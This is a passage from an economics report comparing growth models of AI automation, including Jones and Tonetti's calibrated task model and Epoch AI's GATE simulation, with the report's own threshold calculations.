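where g_A is the improvement in technology and g_K is the growth of the capital stock. Each rise in β makes output respond more strongly to capital, and the extra output pays for more capital. If capital always grew as fast as output, growth would equal g_A/(1 − β), which is 4 percent at half automation, 10 percent at 80 percent and 30 percent at 93 percent (own arithmetic). Capital lags behind output while growth is rising, so the true thresholds are somewhat higher.

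This result is consistent with the growth formula, even though the share itself now seems to set the growth rate. Growth still accelerates because the automation rate, x, rises. Keeping capital's share constant requires x to equal (1 − σ)βg_K, and substituting this into the growth formula gives βg_K again.

Aghion and colleagues say that economists don't know enough about how automation responds to research effort to choose the more realistic path. They call the constant-share path a knife-edge case. Their third simulation, which is meant to look more like recent US history, alternates thirty years of steady automation with thirty years of none, while technology improves slowly throughout. It can produce a period with a high capital share and slow growth. Their steady path also has a weakness, because it requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. Benjamin Jones and Liu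 (2024), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, remove this requirement by letting machines improve as well, and growth can still be balanced.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) also gives a reason why automation might approach 100 percent without reaching it. In its model, machines learn tasks from data. If σ is low enough relative to how quickly the returns to data diminish, more capital goes to the tasks where data is scarce. Machines then keep improving at all tasks, and the economy becomes fully automated only in the limit. This supports the assumption by Aghion and colleagues that automation approaches 100 percent, but it does not establish how fast, which growth depends on.

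### When the share alone sets the growth rate

The formula fails at σ = 1, where the ceiling disappears. Aghion and colleagues begin with this case, using a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira. If α is the share of tasks automated, weighted by importance, and technology improves at a rate g, output per worker grows in the long run at

$$g_y = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}$$

Here a higher automated share permanently raises growth, even if no more tasks are automated afterward. With g at 1 percent, growth is 2 percent when machines do half the tasks, 10 percent when they do 90 percent, and 30 percent when they do 97 percent (own arithmetic). People who expect growth to depend on the *level* of automation probably have a case like this in mind.

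In Zeira's model, capital's share of income equals α, so two centuries of automation should have raised both the capital share and the growth rate. Both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, so Aghion and colleagues use a σ below 1 instead.

Models without bottlenecks can also produce very low thresholds. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector, research included, would be enough for explosive growth. Much of their result comes from AI improving AI, and they set σ at 1, which they acknowledge prevents human tasks from holding back output. They consider bottlenecks important but say that automating *new* tasks fast enough can offset the drag. This is consistent with the growth formula, in which a high enough x produces any growth rate at any σ.

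### Why the last tasks matter most

Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case where every year machines take over 1 percent of the tasks people could do in 2020. Growth is slow at first and extremely fast towards the end, because the last tasks to be automated are the last bottlenecks. In their chart, which fixes the total gain from full automation at 100-fold, growth arrives later the more strongly tasks complement each other.

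A small calculation reproduces the pattern. Let machines do 100 times as much of each automated task as people did in the all-labour economy, let them take over one point of tasks a year for a century, and let workers move freely. Output rises 100-fold in every row, so growth averages 4.7 percent a year in all of them (own arithmetic):

| σ | Growth per year, years 1–50 | Years 51–90 | Years 91–100 |
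|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 3.7% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.8% | 6.7% | 6.6% |
| 0.3 | 2.0% | 5.9% | 14% |
| 0.17 | 1.7% | 5.0% | 20% |

In the bottom row, growth is below the US trend for the first half-century, but output increases more than sixfold in the last decade. Someone who saw only the first half-century might reasonably conclude that automation does little for growth.

The top row shows less of a final burst than Erdil and Besiroglu describe. With weak complementarity and mobile workers, growth peaks at just under 7 percent when machines do a little over 80 percent of tasks. It then declines because by then output is limited by how much the machines can do.

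Limiting machines to 100 times the original output per task changes the threshold table most at high automation shares. At one point a year and σ = 0.5, the table puts 10 percent growth at 79 percent automation and 30 percent growth at 93 percent. With the limit, growth doesn't reach 10 percent until 86 percent automation, and it never comes near 30 percent. At five points a year the difference is small, and growth passes 30 percent at 69 percent automation rather than 66 (own arithmetic). The formula is a good approximation while people still do a third or more of the tasks, but a poor one for the last tenth, when the entire workforce is on a small group of tasks and machines would have to be extraordinarily productive to keep up.

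The σ = 0.5 row is a scenario without explosive growth, which Erdil and Besiroglu write is difficult to construct if full automation is possible. They would object to its pace, since they think full automation would take at most 30 to 40 years once AI starts to speed up growth. Fitting the same 100-fold gain into that time would raise peak growth from about 10 percent to between 25 and 33 percent (own arithmetic), which is close to the threshold for explosive growth, on either side of it. They also acknowledge that the result depends heavily on the supply of machines. If AI only ever adds nine times the work that people put into each task, full automation multiplies output by only ten.

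### Workers who stay put and machines that catch up

The threshold table assumes that people whose tasks disappear start work on other tasks straight away. If they don't, the gain from concentrating workers is lost and growth is only

$$g = g_0 + \frac{\sigma x}{1-\sigma}$$

When automation advances by five percentage points a year, the threshold for 30 percent growth then rises from 76 to 93 percent at σ = 0.3, and from 66 to 83 percent at σ = 0.5. At ten percentage points a year, it rises from 52 to 85 percent at σ = 0.3, and from 32 to 66 percent at σ = 0.5 (own arithmetic).

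Real economies lie somewhere between full mobility and none, and probably closer to none when automation is fast. Even if all displaced workers move, growth of 30 percent requires machines to take over 15 to 21 percent of the remaining tasks every year. If workers are spread evenly across tasks, roughly one in five or six has to find a new kind of work each year, then do so again a few years later. The low thresholds in the bottom rows of the table therefore depend most on mobility when workers would find it hardest to move.

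Machines can push growth away from the formula in either direction. Because output equals the ceiling multiplied by a power of labour's share of income, growth has a third term:

$$g = g_0 + \frac{x}{1-\sigma} + \frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}\,g_{s}$$

where g_s is the growth rate of labour's share. When machines improve on tasks they already do, those tasks become cheap, labour's share rises, and output catches up with its ceiling. The builders and think-piece writers were an extreme example: their economy grew 8.7 percent a year for a decade under a ceiling that never moved.

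The size of this catch-up is limited. Capital earned 42 percent of income in US private business in 2023, so output could rise by 26 percent before reaching its ceiling if σ is 0.3, or by 72 percent if σ is 0.5. Spread over twenty years, this would add 1.2 or 2.7 percentage points to annual growth and then stop (own arithmetic). This hardly affects the 30 percent threshold, but it could easily carry an economy past 5 percent growth. If automation advances by one percentage point a year and σ is 0.5, the threshold for 5 percent growth would fall from 56 percent to zero while the catch-up lasted.

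If an economy automates tasks faster than it can build and improve machines, labour's share falls, the third term is negative, and growth drops below what the formula gives. Jones and Tonetti show that when automation is gradual, handing a task to a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches when the machine costs the same as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine improves and the worker would not have. If labour's share halved over ten years, for example, growth would be 3 percentage points a year lower than the formula gives at σ = 0.3, and 7 points lower at σ = 0.5 (own arithmetic).

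## What do models fitted to past US automation find?

The growth formula takes the automation rate, x, as given. Jones and Tonetti estimate x for the US economy since 1950, then model it as depending on how fast machines improve. If machines improve as they have across US private business, growth in income per person rises slowly from 2 percent a year to about 2.6 percent in 2060. If machines throughout the economy improve relative to people as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches 13 percent after twenty years and later explodes.

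Those figures come from slides that Jones presented in May 2026. The project's numbers have changed with each version. Unless otherwise noted, the calculations here come from the March 2026 draft, which explains the method most fully.

### Measuring past automation

No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches sources and writes reports. For each industry, it listed at least a hundred essential tasks that people could in principle do, then estimated how much of each task machines did, roughly decade by decade.

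In private business, the automated share of tasks, β, rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The number of tasks newly automated each year fell by more than half over this period, from 0.9 per hundred to 0.4. But x, the share of the remaining tasks automated each year, changed little. It was 1.6 percent up to 1975, 1.9 percent from then to 2000 and 1.7 percent after that (own arithmetic). If these estimates are right, the steady x explains why growth stayed near 2 percent.

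Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement". It has no error bars yet, although they plan to repeat the exercise many times to produce some. In the instructions for the car industry, they ask the tool for the fraction of *farms* that have automated each task, presumably a leftover from the agriculture version. They also tell it not to neglect tasks that are now fully mechanised, which guards against an undercount but may bias the list towards automated work.

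If machines did 64 percent of tasks in 2023 instead of 81, x would have averaged half as much since 1950 (own arithmetic). A reasonable task list could give either percentage.

### What the estimate implies about machines and people

Jones and Tonetti use x to split TFP growth into two parts:

$$\text{TFP growth} = g_0 + s_K\,(g_m - g_h)$$

Here g₀ combines people's improvement at their tasks with every source of productivity that helps all tasks equally, such as better product quality. Machines and people improve at their tasks at rates g_m and g_h respectively, and s_K is capital's share of income. The second term is the gain from having machines do some of the tasks, because machines improve faster than people.

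Output per worker and labour's share of income imply that the output ceiling grew 2.3 percent a year for private business. Automation contributed x/(1 − σ), or 2.4 points with x at 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, so g₀ was at most −0.1 percent. TFP grew 1.2 percent a year, so the lead of machines over people must account for at least 1.3 points. Dividing by capital's average share of 35 percent gives a lead of at least 3.6 percentage points a year (3.7 with these rounded inputs).

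The low value of g₀ is surprising because it means that better-skilled workers, better management and better products together added nothing. It is low partly because the official statistics have already removed the contribution of rising education. ChatGPT's x may also be too high, and any overestimate of x directly reduces g₀.

The table gives the results by industry and shows how the machines' lead changes if x was only half of ChatGPT's estimate. The last column is the minimum share of TFP growth that an industry would have lost if automation had stopped in 1950 (private business and agriculture) or in 1987 (the others).

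| Sector | x per year | Machines' lead, at least (points a year) | Lead if x is halved | TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.7% | 3.6 | 0.1 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 2.0% | 3.2 | 0.7 | 28% |
| Computers | 4.2% | 9.5 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4% | 5.5 | 1.4 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1.6% | 8.5 | 2.2 | 50% |
| Software | 3.2% | 3.8 | −1.0 | 50% |

Halving x lowers the minimum share of growth in private business that automation contributed from 87 percent to 4 percent or less (own arithmetic; Jones and Tonetti leave those cells of their table blank). The true share could still be much larger.

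Some evidence for the automation story doesn't rely on ChatGPT. Standard growth accounts can be split into a part that makes labour more effective and a part that makes capital more effective, and the capital part fell by 1.0 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti credit the economist Alwyn Young with first documenting this pattern. Taken literally, it means machinery has been getting worse since 1950. The decline makes more sense if firms kept spreading their machines over new tasks, which lowers the amount of capital on each one. This supports the view that a good deal of automation took place, but it doesn't show whether x was 1.7 percent or 0.9 percent.

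Jones and Tonetti attribute 87 percent of past growth to automation under one definition and zero percent under another. The zero counts only the moment when a task switches from labor to machines, which brings no gain in itself. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a webinar the two gave in February, puts the share at around half, while the January draft of their paper put it at essentially all.

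### How the simulation works

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti need a reason for machines to improve, and they use a stock of ideas, Q. Researchers add to it according to

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = c\,R\,Q^{-2}$$

where R is research spending, a fixed share of output, and c is a constant. Dividing both sides by Q shows that the growth rate of ideas is proportional to R/Q³. Ideas get harder to find: once the stock has doubled, the same growth rate takes eight times the spending. With output growing 3 percent a year in total (2 percent per person plus 1 percent population growth), ideas grow 1 percent a year.

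Each 1 percent rise in the stock of ideas makes people 0.5 percent better at their tasks. The same rise makes machines about 4 percent better in the private business case and 10 percent better in the computer case. These values reproduce the leads of 3.6 and 9.5 points in the table. Households invest 20 percent of output in machines, 5 percent of machines wear out each year, and σ is 0.3.

The model lines up tasks from the easiest for a machine to the hardest, and firms work their way along the line. How far they get in a year depends on how steeply the difficulty rises. Jones and Tonetti fit the slope, μ, to the history of β and of capital's share of income. When that share is stable, their equations give

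$$x = \frac{(g_m - g_h) + g_k}{\mu}$$

where g_k is the growth of capital per worker, which here equals the growth of wages relative to the cost of machines. In the slow case, machines gain 3.6 percent on people in a year and wages rise 2 percent relative to machine costs. Machines are thus 5.6 percent more competitive than the year before. With μ at 3.93, this gets firms through 5.6/3.93, or 1.4 percent, of the remaining tasks. In the fast case it is 11.5/3.93, or 2.9 percent (own arithmetic). (The March draft prints 3.46 for μ and 3.93 for a second parameter, but its other results fit only if the two are the other way round.)

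Automating more tasks raises output. A fixed share of that output pays for research, and the new ideas improve machines, which can then automate more tasks. Jones and Tonetti call this feedback loop a flywheel.

The fast case uses only part of the computer industry's performance, although Jones and Tonetti describe it as making the entire economy grow like that industry. Computer makers' TFP grew 12.8 percent a year, and the accounting attributes up to 9.0 points of that to g₀, probably because computers themselves improved so much. The simulation includes the machines' 9.5-point lead but omits the 9.0 points, which is why growth in the fast case starts at about 4 percent and not in double figures. The lead is also sensitive to x. Halving x reduces it to 2.0 points, less than the 3.6 in the current slow case.

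The second assumption matters for the slow case. If g₀ is −0.1 percent and people improve by 0.5 percent a year, everything else in g₀ must have reduced productivity by 0.6 percent a year. The simulations start with this drag and let it fade slowly to zero. A simplified version of the model, which holds capital's share constant and shrinks the drag by 2 percent of its size each year, matches the March growth rates for the slow case to within a tenth of a percentage point through 2080. If the drag stays at 0.6 percent instead, growth in that version stays just under 2 percent for the rest of the century (own arithmetic). So the slow case's modest acceleration appears to come from the fading of a drag that nobody has explained and that could be a by-product of ChatGPT's estimates. The fast case barely depends on this fading, because its machines improve quickly enough to accelerate growth on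 their own.

### The growth paths

The table shows growth in income per person in each version. Some dates were read from charts. "Explosive" means that income in the model becomes infinite around or before that date, a sign that the model no longer describes any real economy.

| Version and case | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 | 2060 | 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, only case | 1.4% | – | 1.8% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
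| March, private business | 2.0% | – | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| May, past patterns continue | 2.0% | – | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| March, computers | 4.2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | explosive | – |
| May, "Moore's Law Everywhere" | 4.7% | 7.3% | 13.0% | explosive | – |

In the introduction to the March draft, growth in the slow case reaches 2.5 percent by 2075. In the same draft's charts and in the simplified model, it reaches that rate in about 2060, with growth near 2.8 percent by 2075. Either way, an ordinary household would hardly notice, because income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent, or 15 percent higher in the May version. In the fast case, income in 2040 is 2.4 times what steady 2 percent growth would have produced in the March draft, and 3.2 times in the May slides.

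Most of the early public discussion was about the January draft, which Jones was still using for talks in February. In that draft, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5 and found a lead for machines of 5 percentage points a year. They projected that output would be 4 percent higher by 2040, and 19 percent higher by 2060, than without the acceleration. Instead of a computer-industry case, they tried a one-time 25 percent rise in research productivity, which raised the 2040 gain from 4 percent to 22 percent. Coey cites the 4 percent gain, along with a growth explosion that might be detectable some time after 2100, as typical of how economists see AI. The March draft, which came out less than three weeks after his essay, included a path on which income becomes infinite around 2060.

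By July, according to Bayesian Investor, σ had fallen to 0.2, its third value in about six months. The slow case has hardly changed, because every version has to reproduce the same history. With a lower σ, past automation explains less of past growth, so the fit attributes more to other sources, and the economy still starts out growing at about its usual rate. The fast case isn't constrained by history in this way, and its projected growth rate for 2040 rose from 9.6 percent in March to 13 percent in May. A lower σ should have reduced that rate, so something else in the calibration has probably changed too.

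Other forecasts for the coming decade are in the same range as the slow case or a little above it. Jones and Tonetti mention the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. They also mention a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who use the same approach with different inputs and get 0.7 points a year.

The fast case assumes that machines abruptly start improving at the computer industry's pace in 2020, which implies that income per person should be growing by more than 5 percent a year by 2026. That has not happened, so it is more sensible to count years from whenever such a break begins. Growth then reaches 10 percent about 21 years after the break on the March figures, or about 16 years on the May figures (own arithmetic).

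### Three futures for the last tasks

Historical data show how quickly tasks have become automatable, but not whether machines will ever be able to do the last few. Jones and Tonetti therefore run each simulation three times.

In the first run, machines eventually do every task, capital's share of income rises to 100 percent and growth explodes. In the second, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, capital's share falls to zero and growth falls to 0.5 percent a year. In the third run, the baseline, the share of tasks done by machines approaches 100 percent but never reaches it, and capital's share settles at around 36 percent. Growth in this run depends on how strongly automation feeds back into itself. It climbs very slowly towards 19 percent a year if the strength of that feedback is based on private business, but explodes if it is based on computers.

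In the slow case, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so an economist in 2090 with perfect data on growth and wages could not tell whether the economy was heading for explosive growth or stagnation. The paths diverge much sooner in the fast case. People would do only the last 3 percent of tasks in the early 2050s, and growth would already be near 20 percent (own arithmetic).

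In the fast case, growth passes the 5 and 10 percent thresholds long before the last tasks matter, so it reaches them even if machines can never do those tasks. In the slow case, if people keep 3 percent of tasks, growth peaks below 4 percent and reaches neither threshold (own arithmetic).

### The share of tasks automated at 5 and 10 percent growth

Jones and Tonetti chart future growth but not future β, so the share has to be worked out from the growth rates. As long as capital's share of income is stable, the growth formula can be turned round:

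$$x = (1-\sigma)(g - g_0)$$

In the March version of the fast case, growth starts at 4.2 percent and g₀ at −0.1 percent, so x is 0.7 × 4.3, or 3.0 percent. By 2040 growth is 9.6 percent, g₀ has risen to about 0.5 percent as people learn faster and the drag fades, and x is a little over 6 percent. x averages about 4.3 percent over the twenty years, which reduces the tasks left to people from 20 per hundred in 2020 to between 8 and 9 in 2040. Machines then do 91 or 92 percent of tasks.

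The same calculation for the slow case gives an average x of about 1.5 percent, which leaves people with between 8 and 9 of every 100 tasks after 55 years, as in the fast case. Machines do about 91 percent of all tasks by 2075 in the slow case and by 2040 in the fast case, but growth at those dates is below 3 percent in the slow case and nearly 10 percent in the fast one. Growth differs because the pace of automation, x, is then about 1.7 percent a year in the slow case and over 6 percent in the fast one.

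The next table extends the estimate to the two thresholds. All its figures are this report's own calculations, and the distant dates in the first row are very rough. The figures in brackets are shares of the tasks people did in 2020.

| Case | Growth passes 5% | Tasks automated by then | Growth passes 10% | Tasks automated by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, private business | about 2170 | 99% (95%) | after 2250 | over 99.9% |
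| March, computers | about 2025 | 83% (15%) | about 2041 | 92% (60%) |
| May, "Moore's Law Everywhere" | about 2021 | 81% (5%) | about 2036 | 91% (55%) |

The shares at 5 percent growth are low mainly because the fast case starts suddenly, with growth already at 4.2 or 4.7 percent. The shares at 10 percent growth are more informative about automation, because by then the economy has been through a decade and a half or more of rapid automation. They are also fairly robust. Jones and Tonetti state an initial automation rate of 4 percent for the computer case, although their growth rate implies 3 percent, and starting from 4 percent would raise the share from 92 percent to about 94 percent.

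Jones's view is that machines must take over the vast majority of weak links before growth accelerates. His own model fits that view if we count all tasks. But if we count only the tasks that people did in 2020, a little over half of them are automated when growth in the model reaches 10 percent.

### Is the past a good guide?

Jones thinks it distinctly possible that AI will speed up growth, and he does not present the slow case as his forecast. In the May talk he said he expected AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. His argument is about timing. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to transform the economy. Driverless vehicles completed a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005, and self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years later.

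The essay also points out that earlier inventions, such as better instruments and computers, already automated some research work, yet growth stayed at 2 percent. Conversable Economist infers that the whole run of past inventions may have been needed just to keep growth at that rate. The accounting supports this, since it attributes 2.4 percentage points of growth a year to automation, which is more than the entire US trend. AI that only continued this past pattern of automation would therefore leave growth unchanged.

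Jones adds that the harms may come before the benefits. Breaking a single link in a chain can do great damage, and an AI that is superhuman at software could help someone attack the financial system well before it raises GDP much.

Bayesian Investor rejects the historical rate of automation as a guide to the future. He notes that the data behind the estimates end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effects of general-purpose AI. Newer systems apply what they learn on one task to the next, unlike earlier machines, which each did one job, and he expects this to extend to physical work.

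He also says, correctly, that Jones's model would produce his own forecast of at least 30 percent growth if given his assumptions. At σ = 0.2, growth of 30 percent requires an x of about 24 percent a year. Machines would have to take over nine-tenths of people's remaining tasks within a decade, leaving people with fewer than two of the original hundred (own arithmetic). The capable robots he expects by about 2030 might do that if they were cheap. But he is less convincing when he blames the slow growth in Jones's results almost entirely on σ. With x at 1.7 percent, raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 adds about 1.3 points to growth, while tripling x with σ at 0.2 adds more than 4 points.

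## What do models driven by AI computing power find?

Jones and Tonetti base the pace of automation on its past pace. Other modellers base it on growth in the computing power behind AI, so in their models automation is much faster and economic growth accelerates at a lower share of automated tasks. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes the default run of Epoch AI's GATE simulation, in which world output can grow more than 20 percent a year when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Growth reaches 30 percent a year when AI has automated somewhere between 50 and 70 percent of tasks.

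### From investment to training runs

In GATE, a hypothetical planner divides world output each year among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, research on better chips and research on better algorithms. The last three raise effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half as many operations, effective compute doubles without any new chips.

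The simulation starts in 2025. According to Epoch AI's documentation, algorithms at first become 70 percent more efficient each year and new chips 27.5 percent more efficient. Better algorithms improve every chip already in use, while better chip designs help only as firms buy new chips. About 30 percent of the chip stock wears out each year. Research has steeply diminishing returns, so doubling research spending speeds up progress by only 10 percent (own arithmetic).

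Expanding quickly is also expensive, because a chip factory takes about two years to build and depends on specialised suppliers. With the default settings, firms that add as many chips in a year as already exist pay ten times as much per chip as firms that expand slowly (own arithmetic).

### From training runs to tasks

The planner splits effective compute between running AI systems and training them to do more tasks. The largest training run at the start of the simulation took 5 × 10^25 operations, and GATE assumes that training AI to do every task would take 10^36.5, about 60 billion times as many. The 10^36.5 figure comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which compared AI training with the computation done by human brains and by evolution. It is very uncertain, and Epoch AI allows values from 10^33 to 10^41.

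AI takes over no new tasks until training passes a threshold a little under six factors of ten below full automation. From there, the automated share f rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, C:

$$f = 0.1 + 0.9\times\frac{\log_{10}C - 30.6}{5.9}$$

Each tenfold increase in training compute therefore automates another 15 percent of tasks (own arithmetic). The distance between the threshold and full automation is called the FLOP gap, a term from Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI progress. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, the usual unit of computing.)

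A system can also make up for a smaller training run by using more computing power when it runs. In GATE, using 100 times as much can replace a tenfold larger training run, up to a limit at which a run counts as about 300 times its actual size. AI then starts to take over new tasks once a training run reaches roughly 10^28 operations, and it can do every task at 10^34 (own arithmetic).

The planner in GATE could reach the first of these thresholds in about a year without buying any more chips (own arithmetic). The simulation starts with enough chips for 10^28 operations a year, about 200 times the amount used in the largest training run at that point, and the planner can put all of them into a single run. In reality, the chips belong to rival companies, which also use them for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI defends the simplification by arguing that a few large laboratories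 already do most training. Even so, the simplification probably explains much of why growth accelerates so early in the simulation.

### From tasks to digital workers

*GATE* measures AI labor in digital workers. One digital worker is the computing needed to do as much of a task as one person does. For the easiest task, a digital worker needs 10^15 operations a year, an estimate based on early software for reading printed characters. For the hardest, it needs 10^24, about 30 times what the human brain is thought to perform in a year.

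The starting stock of chips could supply 10 trillion digital workers for the easiest task, or 10,000 for the hardest (our calculation). Tasks that AI learns early soon stop limiting output, but those it learns late keep limiting it until the world has far more computing power.

Within each automated task, the model adds digital and human workers together. It then combines the tasks using GATE's default ρ of −0.65 (a σ of about 0.61), and combines the result with ordinary capital. Part of the extra output pays for more chips and research, and the cycle repeats. Total factor productivity is constant, so all growth comes from more people, digital workers and capital.

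The evidence for the default ρ is thin. Epoch AI drew on a survey of estimates, ranging from 0.45 to 0.87, of how easily capital substitutes for labour across the whole economy. It used roughly the midpoint of that range, measured in ρ, for how easily one labour task substitutes for another, although the two may not be similar.

### Growth at each share of tasks

GATE's shares start at 10 percent. The table converts them using the earlier assumption that machines already do 81 percent of all tasks (own arithmetic). The last row is from a more cautious version of the model.

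| Run | World growth | Share on GATE's scale | Share of today's labour tasks | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | above 20% | 30% | 22% | 85% |
| Default | 30% | 50–70% | 44–67% | 89–94% |
| With three added obstacles | 12% | 40% | 33% | 87% |

The conversion is rough because the 81 percent covers US private business, while GATE models the whole world. GATE's share also counts the tasks AI *can* do, although the planner may run only a few digital workers on the newest tasks, where they are most expensive.

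These results look extreme beside Jones and Tonetti's, but the growth formula accounts for most of the difference. Labour tasks have an exponent of 0.65 in GATE's production function, so with ordinary capital and the human workforce held fixed, growth is

$$g = \frac{0.65\,x}{1-\sigma} = 1.65\,x$$

where x is again the fraction of the remaining tasks that AI takes over each year. Suppose training compute triples every year, which is close to the trend of five factors of ten per decade that Epoch AI cites. The automated share then rises by 7.2 percentage points a year. When AI can do 40 percent of tasks, that is 12 percent of those remaining, and output grows 20 percent a year. At 60 percent, output grows 30 percent a year (own arithmetic). GATE passes 20 percent growth a little sooner than this, presumably because its ordinary capital grows as well.

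At the historical pace of 1.7 percent, the same formula gives growth of 2.8 percent a year. GATE's production function does not make growth explosive by itself. At the pace of compute growth just assumed, even Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 would give growth of nearly 10 percent when AI can do 30 percent of tasks (own arithmetic). The two models differ mainly in how fast automation proceeds.

### Slower compute growth and harder tasks

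The next table shows the share of tasks automated when growth passes each mark, on GATE's scale. The figures are this report's own calculations and use the same simplifications. The wide gap is 8.6 factors of ten between the first new task and the last, which is the largest possible in GATE with its default requirement for full automation. "At once" means as soon as AI starts to take over new tasks.

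| Yearly growth of training compute | 10% growth, default gap | 20% growth, default gap | 30% growth, default gap | 10% growth, wide gap | 20% growth, wide gap | 30% growth, wide gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 56% | 78% | 85% | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| 2-fold | 25% | 62% | 75% | 48% | 74% | 83% |
| 3-fold | at once | 40% | 60% | 18% | 59% | 73% |
| 5-fold | at once | 13% | 42% | at once | 40% | 60% |

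If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year and the gap were wide, growth would not reach 30 percent until AI could do 90 percent of the tasks on GATE's scale, or about 98 percent of all tasks. That is well within what Jones would call the vast majority.

If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap means that AI starts on new tasks earlier but works through them more slowly, so it does not necessarily delay the acceleration. Raising the requirement delays the acceleration and also widens the gap, because GATE sets the gap as a fraction of the distance still to go. With compute tripling every year, growth reaches 30 percent when 41 percent of tasks are automated if full automation takes 10^33 operations, and when 72 percent are automated if it takes 10^41 (own arithmetic).

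In Epoch AI's experience, the settings that matter most are the requirement for full automation, the size of the gap, and the returns to research on chips and algorithms. All of them affect the results through the pace of automation. Epoch AI does not include substitution between tasks among these settings.

Potlogea and Ho ran GATE with much stronger complementarity. They report, without giving growth rates, that growth typically still accelerates massively within the first five years. The formula suggests that stronger complementarity would still raise the threshold. At ρ = −5, the strongest complementarity GATE allows, and with compute tripling every year, growth passes 20 percent when AI can do 72 percent of tasks instead of 40 percent, and it passes 30 percent when AI can do 81 percent of tasks instead of 60 percent (own arithmetic).

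Compute growth could also slow for physical reasons. *GATE* cites Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who find that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Full automation in the default run takes 10^34 effective operations. Even if algorithms became 10,000 times more efficient, the most GATE allows by default, that would still take 10^30 actual operations (own arithmetic), which is within the range where the limit might apply. The simulation includes neither this limit nor any shortage of training data.

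### Adding obstacles

Potlogea and Ho regard the default results as far too aggressive. They consider it extremely unlikely that world output will grow by 23 percent in 2027, as it does in the default run. To restrain the model, they switched on three optional obstacles together:

- Investors see only a tenth of the benefit of their research spending, because other firms copy the results.
- Investors think there is a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks.
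- Nobody whose task is automated ever moves to another one.

When AI can do 40 percent of tasks, growth reaches 12 percent a year, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth becomes explosive only around full automation.

GATE's assumption that workers can't change tasks probably explains most of this result. Without the gain from moving workers, the growth formula becomes g = x, and if compute triples every year, x is 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks (own arithmetic). The exact match with GATE is partly luck, since the other two obstacles should also slow the growth of compute. The formula fits less well later on, predicting 30 percent growth at 76 percent of tasks, while GATE doesn't reach that rate until nearly all tasks are automated. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of digital workers, even for the hardest tasks, where the supply is limited.

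Including investors' doubts in GATE is a weaker test than it appears, because investors revise their beliefs as soon as AI does something they thought might be impossible. Once AI has automated more than 30 percent of tasks, they are certain it will eventually do everything. Their doubts are gone by the 40 percent mark, so the 12 percent figure doesn't show how an economy would grow while investors remained unsure.

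### Twenty-five trillion dollars

GATE's investment results are even further from reality than its growth rates. In the default run, the best plan for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, almost a quarter of world output. GATE's estimate of actual spending on AI computing is $200 billion a year. The $25 trillion figure is so large because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and if AI could do all their work, reaching that point even slightly sooner would be worth an enormous sum.

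Real investors have not behaved this way, and Potlogea and Ho say they can't fully explain why. Companies may expect to keep only a small part of the benefits, or fear regulation and heavy taxes. Robots for physical work may also be expensive. Assuming that investors undervalue research barely changes the result by itself, but adding their doubts brings AI investment down to around 15 percent of world output, which is still more than $16 trillion (own arithmetic). Potlogea and Ho take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, although they accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see.

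That second explanation deserves more weight than they give it. Unlike the default planner, actual investors don't know for certain whether full automation is possible or how much computing it will take.

However, the investment figure matters less for growth than one might expect, because GATE makes rapid expansion so costly. With the model's starting values, spending $25 trillion on chips in 2025 instead of $200 billion would buy only about four times as many (own arithmetic). If an economy invested far less than the planner does, its compute would grow more slowly, but by much less than a factor of a hundred.

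### Is GATE too fast or too slow?

The hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, study the economics of AI, and they write that GATE's growth figure for 2027 nearly had them falling off their chairs. Epoch AI says that GATE's results show what follows from a set of assumptions and are not its own forecasts. The general patterns are more reliable than the numbers. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* is much more cautious than GATE's default run, and puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

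One of the two outside reviews that Epoch AI published calls the fixed value of ρ a significant limitation. AI that begins by doing routine work for experienced staff might later supervise or replace them, and a single constant can't describe both stages. The review also notes that GATE doesn't include new tasks for people, such as taking part in trials of AI-developed drugs. If such tasks kept appearing, the automated share would rise more slowly than it does in the model.

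The other reviewer, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, thinks GATE is far too conservative. He argues that its assumptions effectively ignore AI that is faster or better than people. A more capable system in GATE can do more tasks and may be cheaper to run, but it never does research that people could not. Greenblatt found even the model's 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than his median expectation. He spent about three hours on the review and skimmed parts of the paper, but he is right about the omission.

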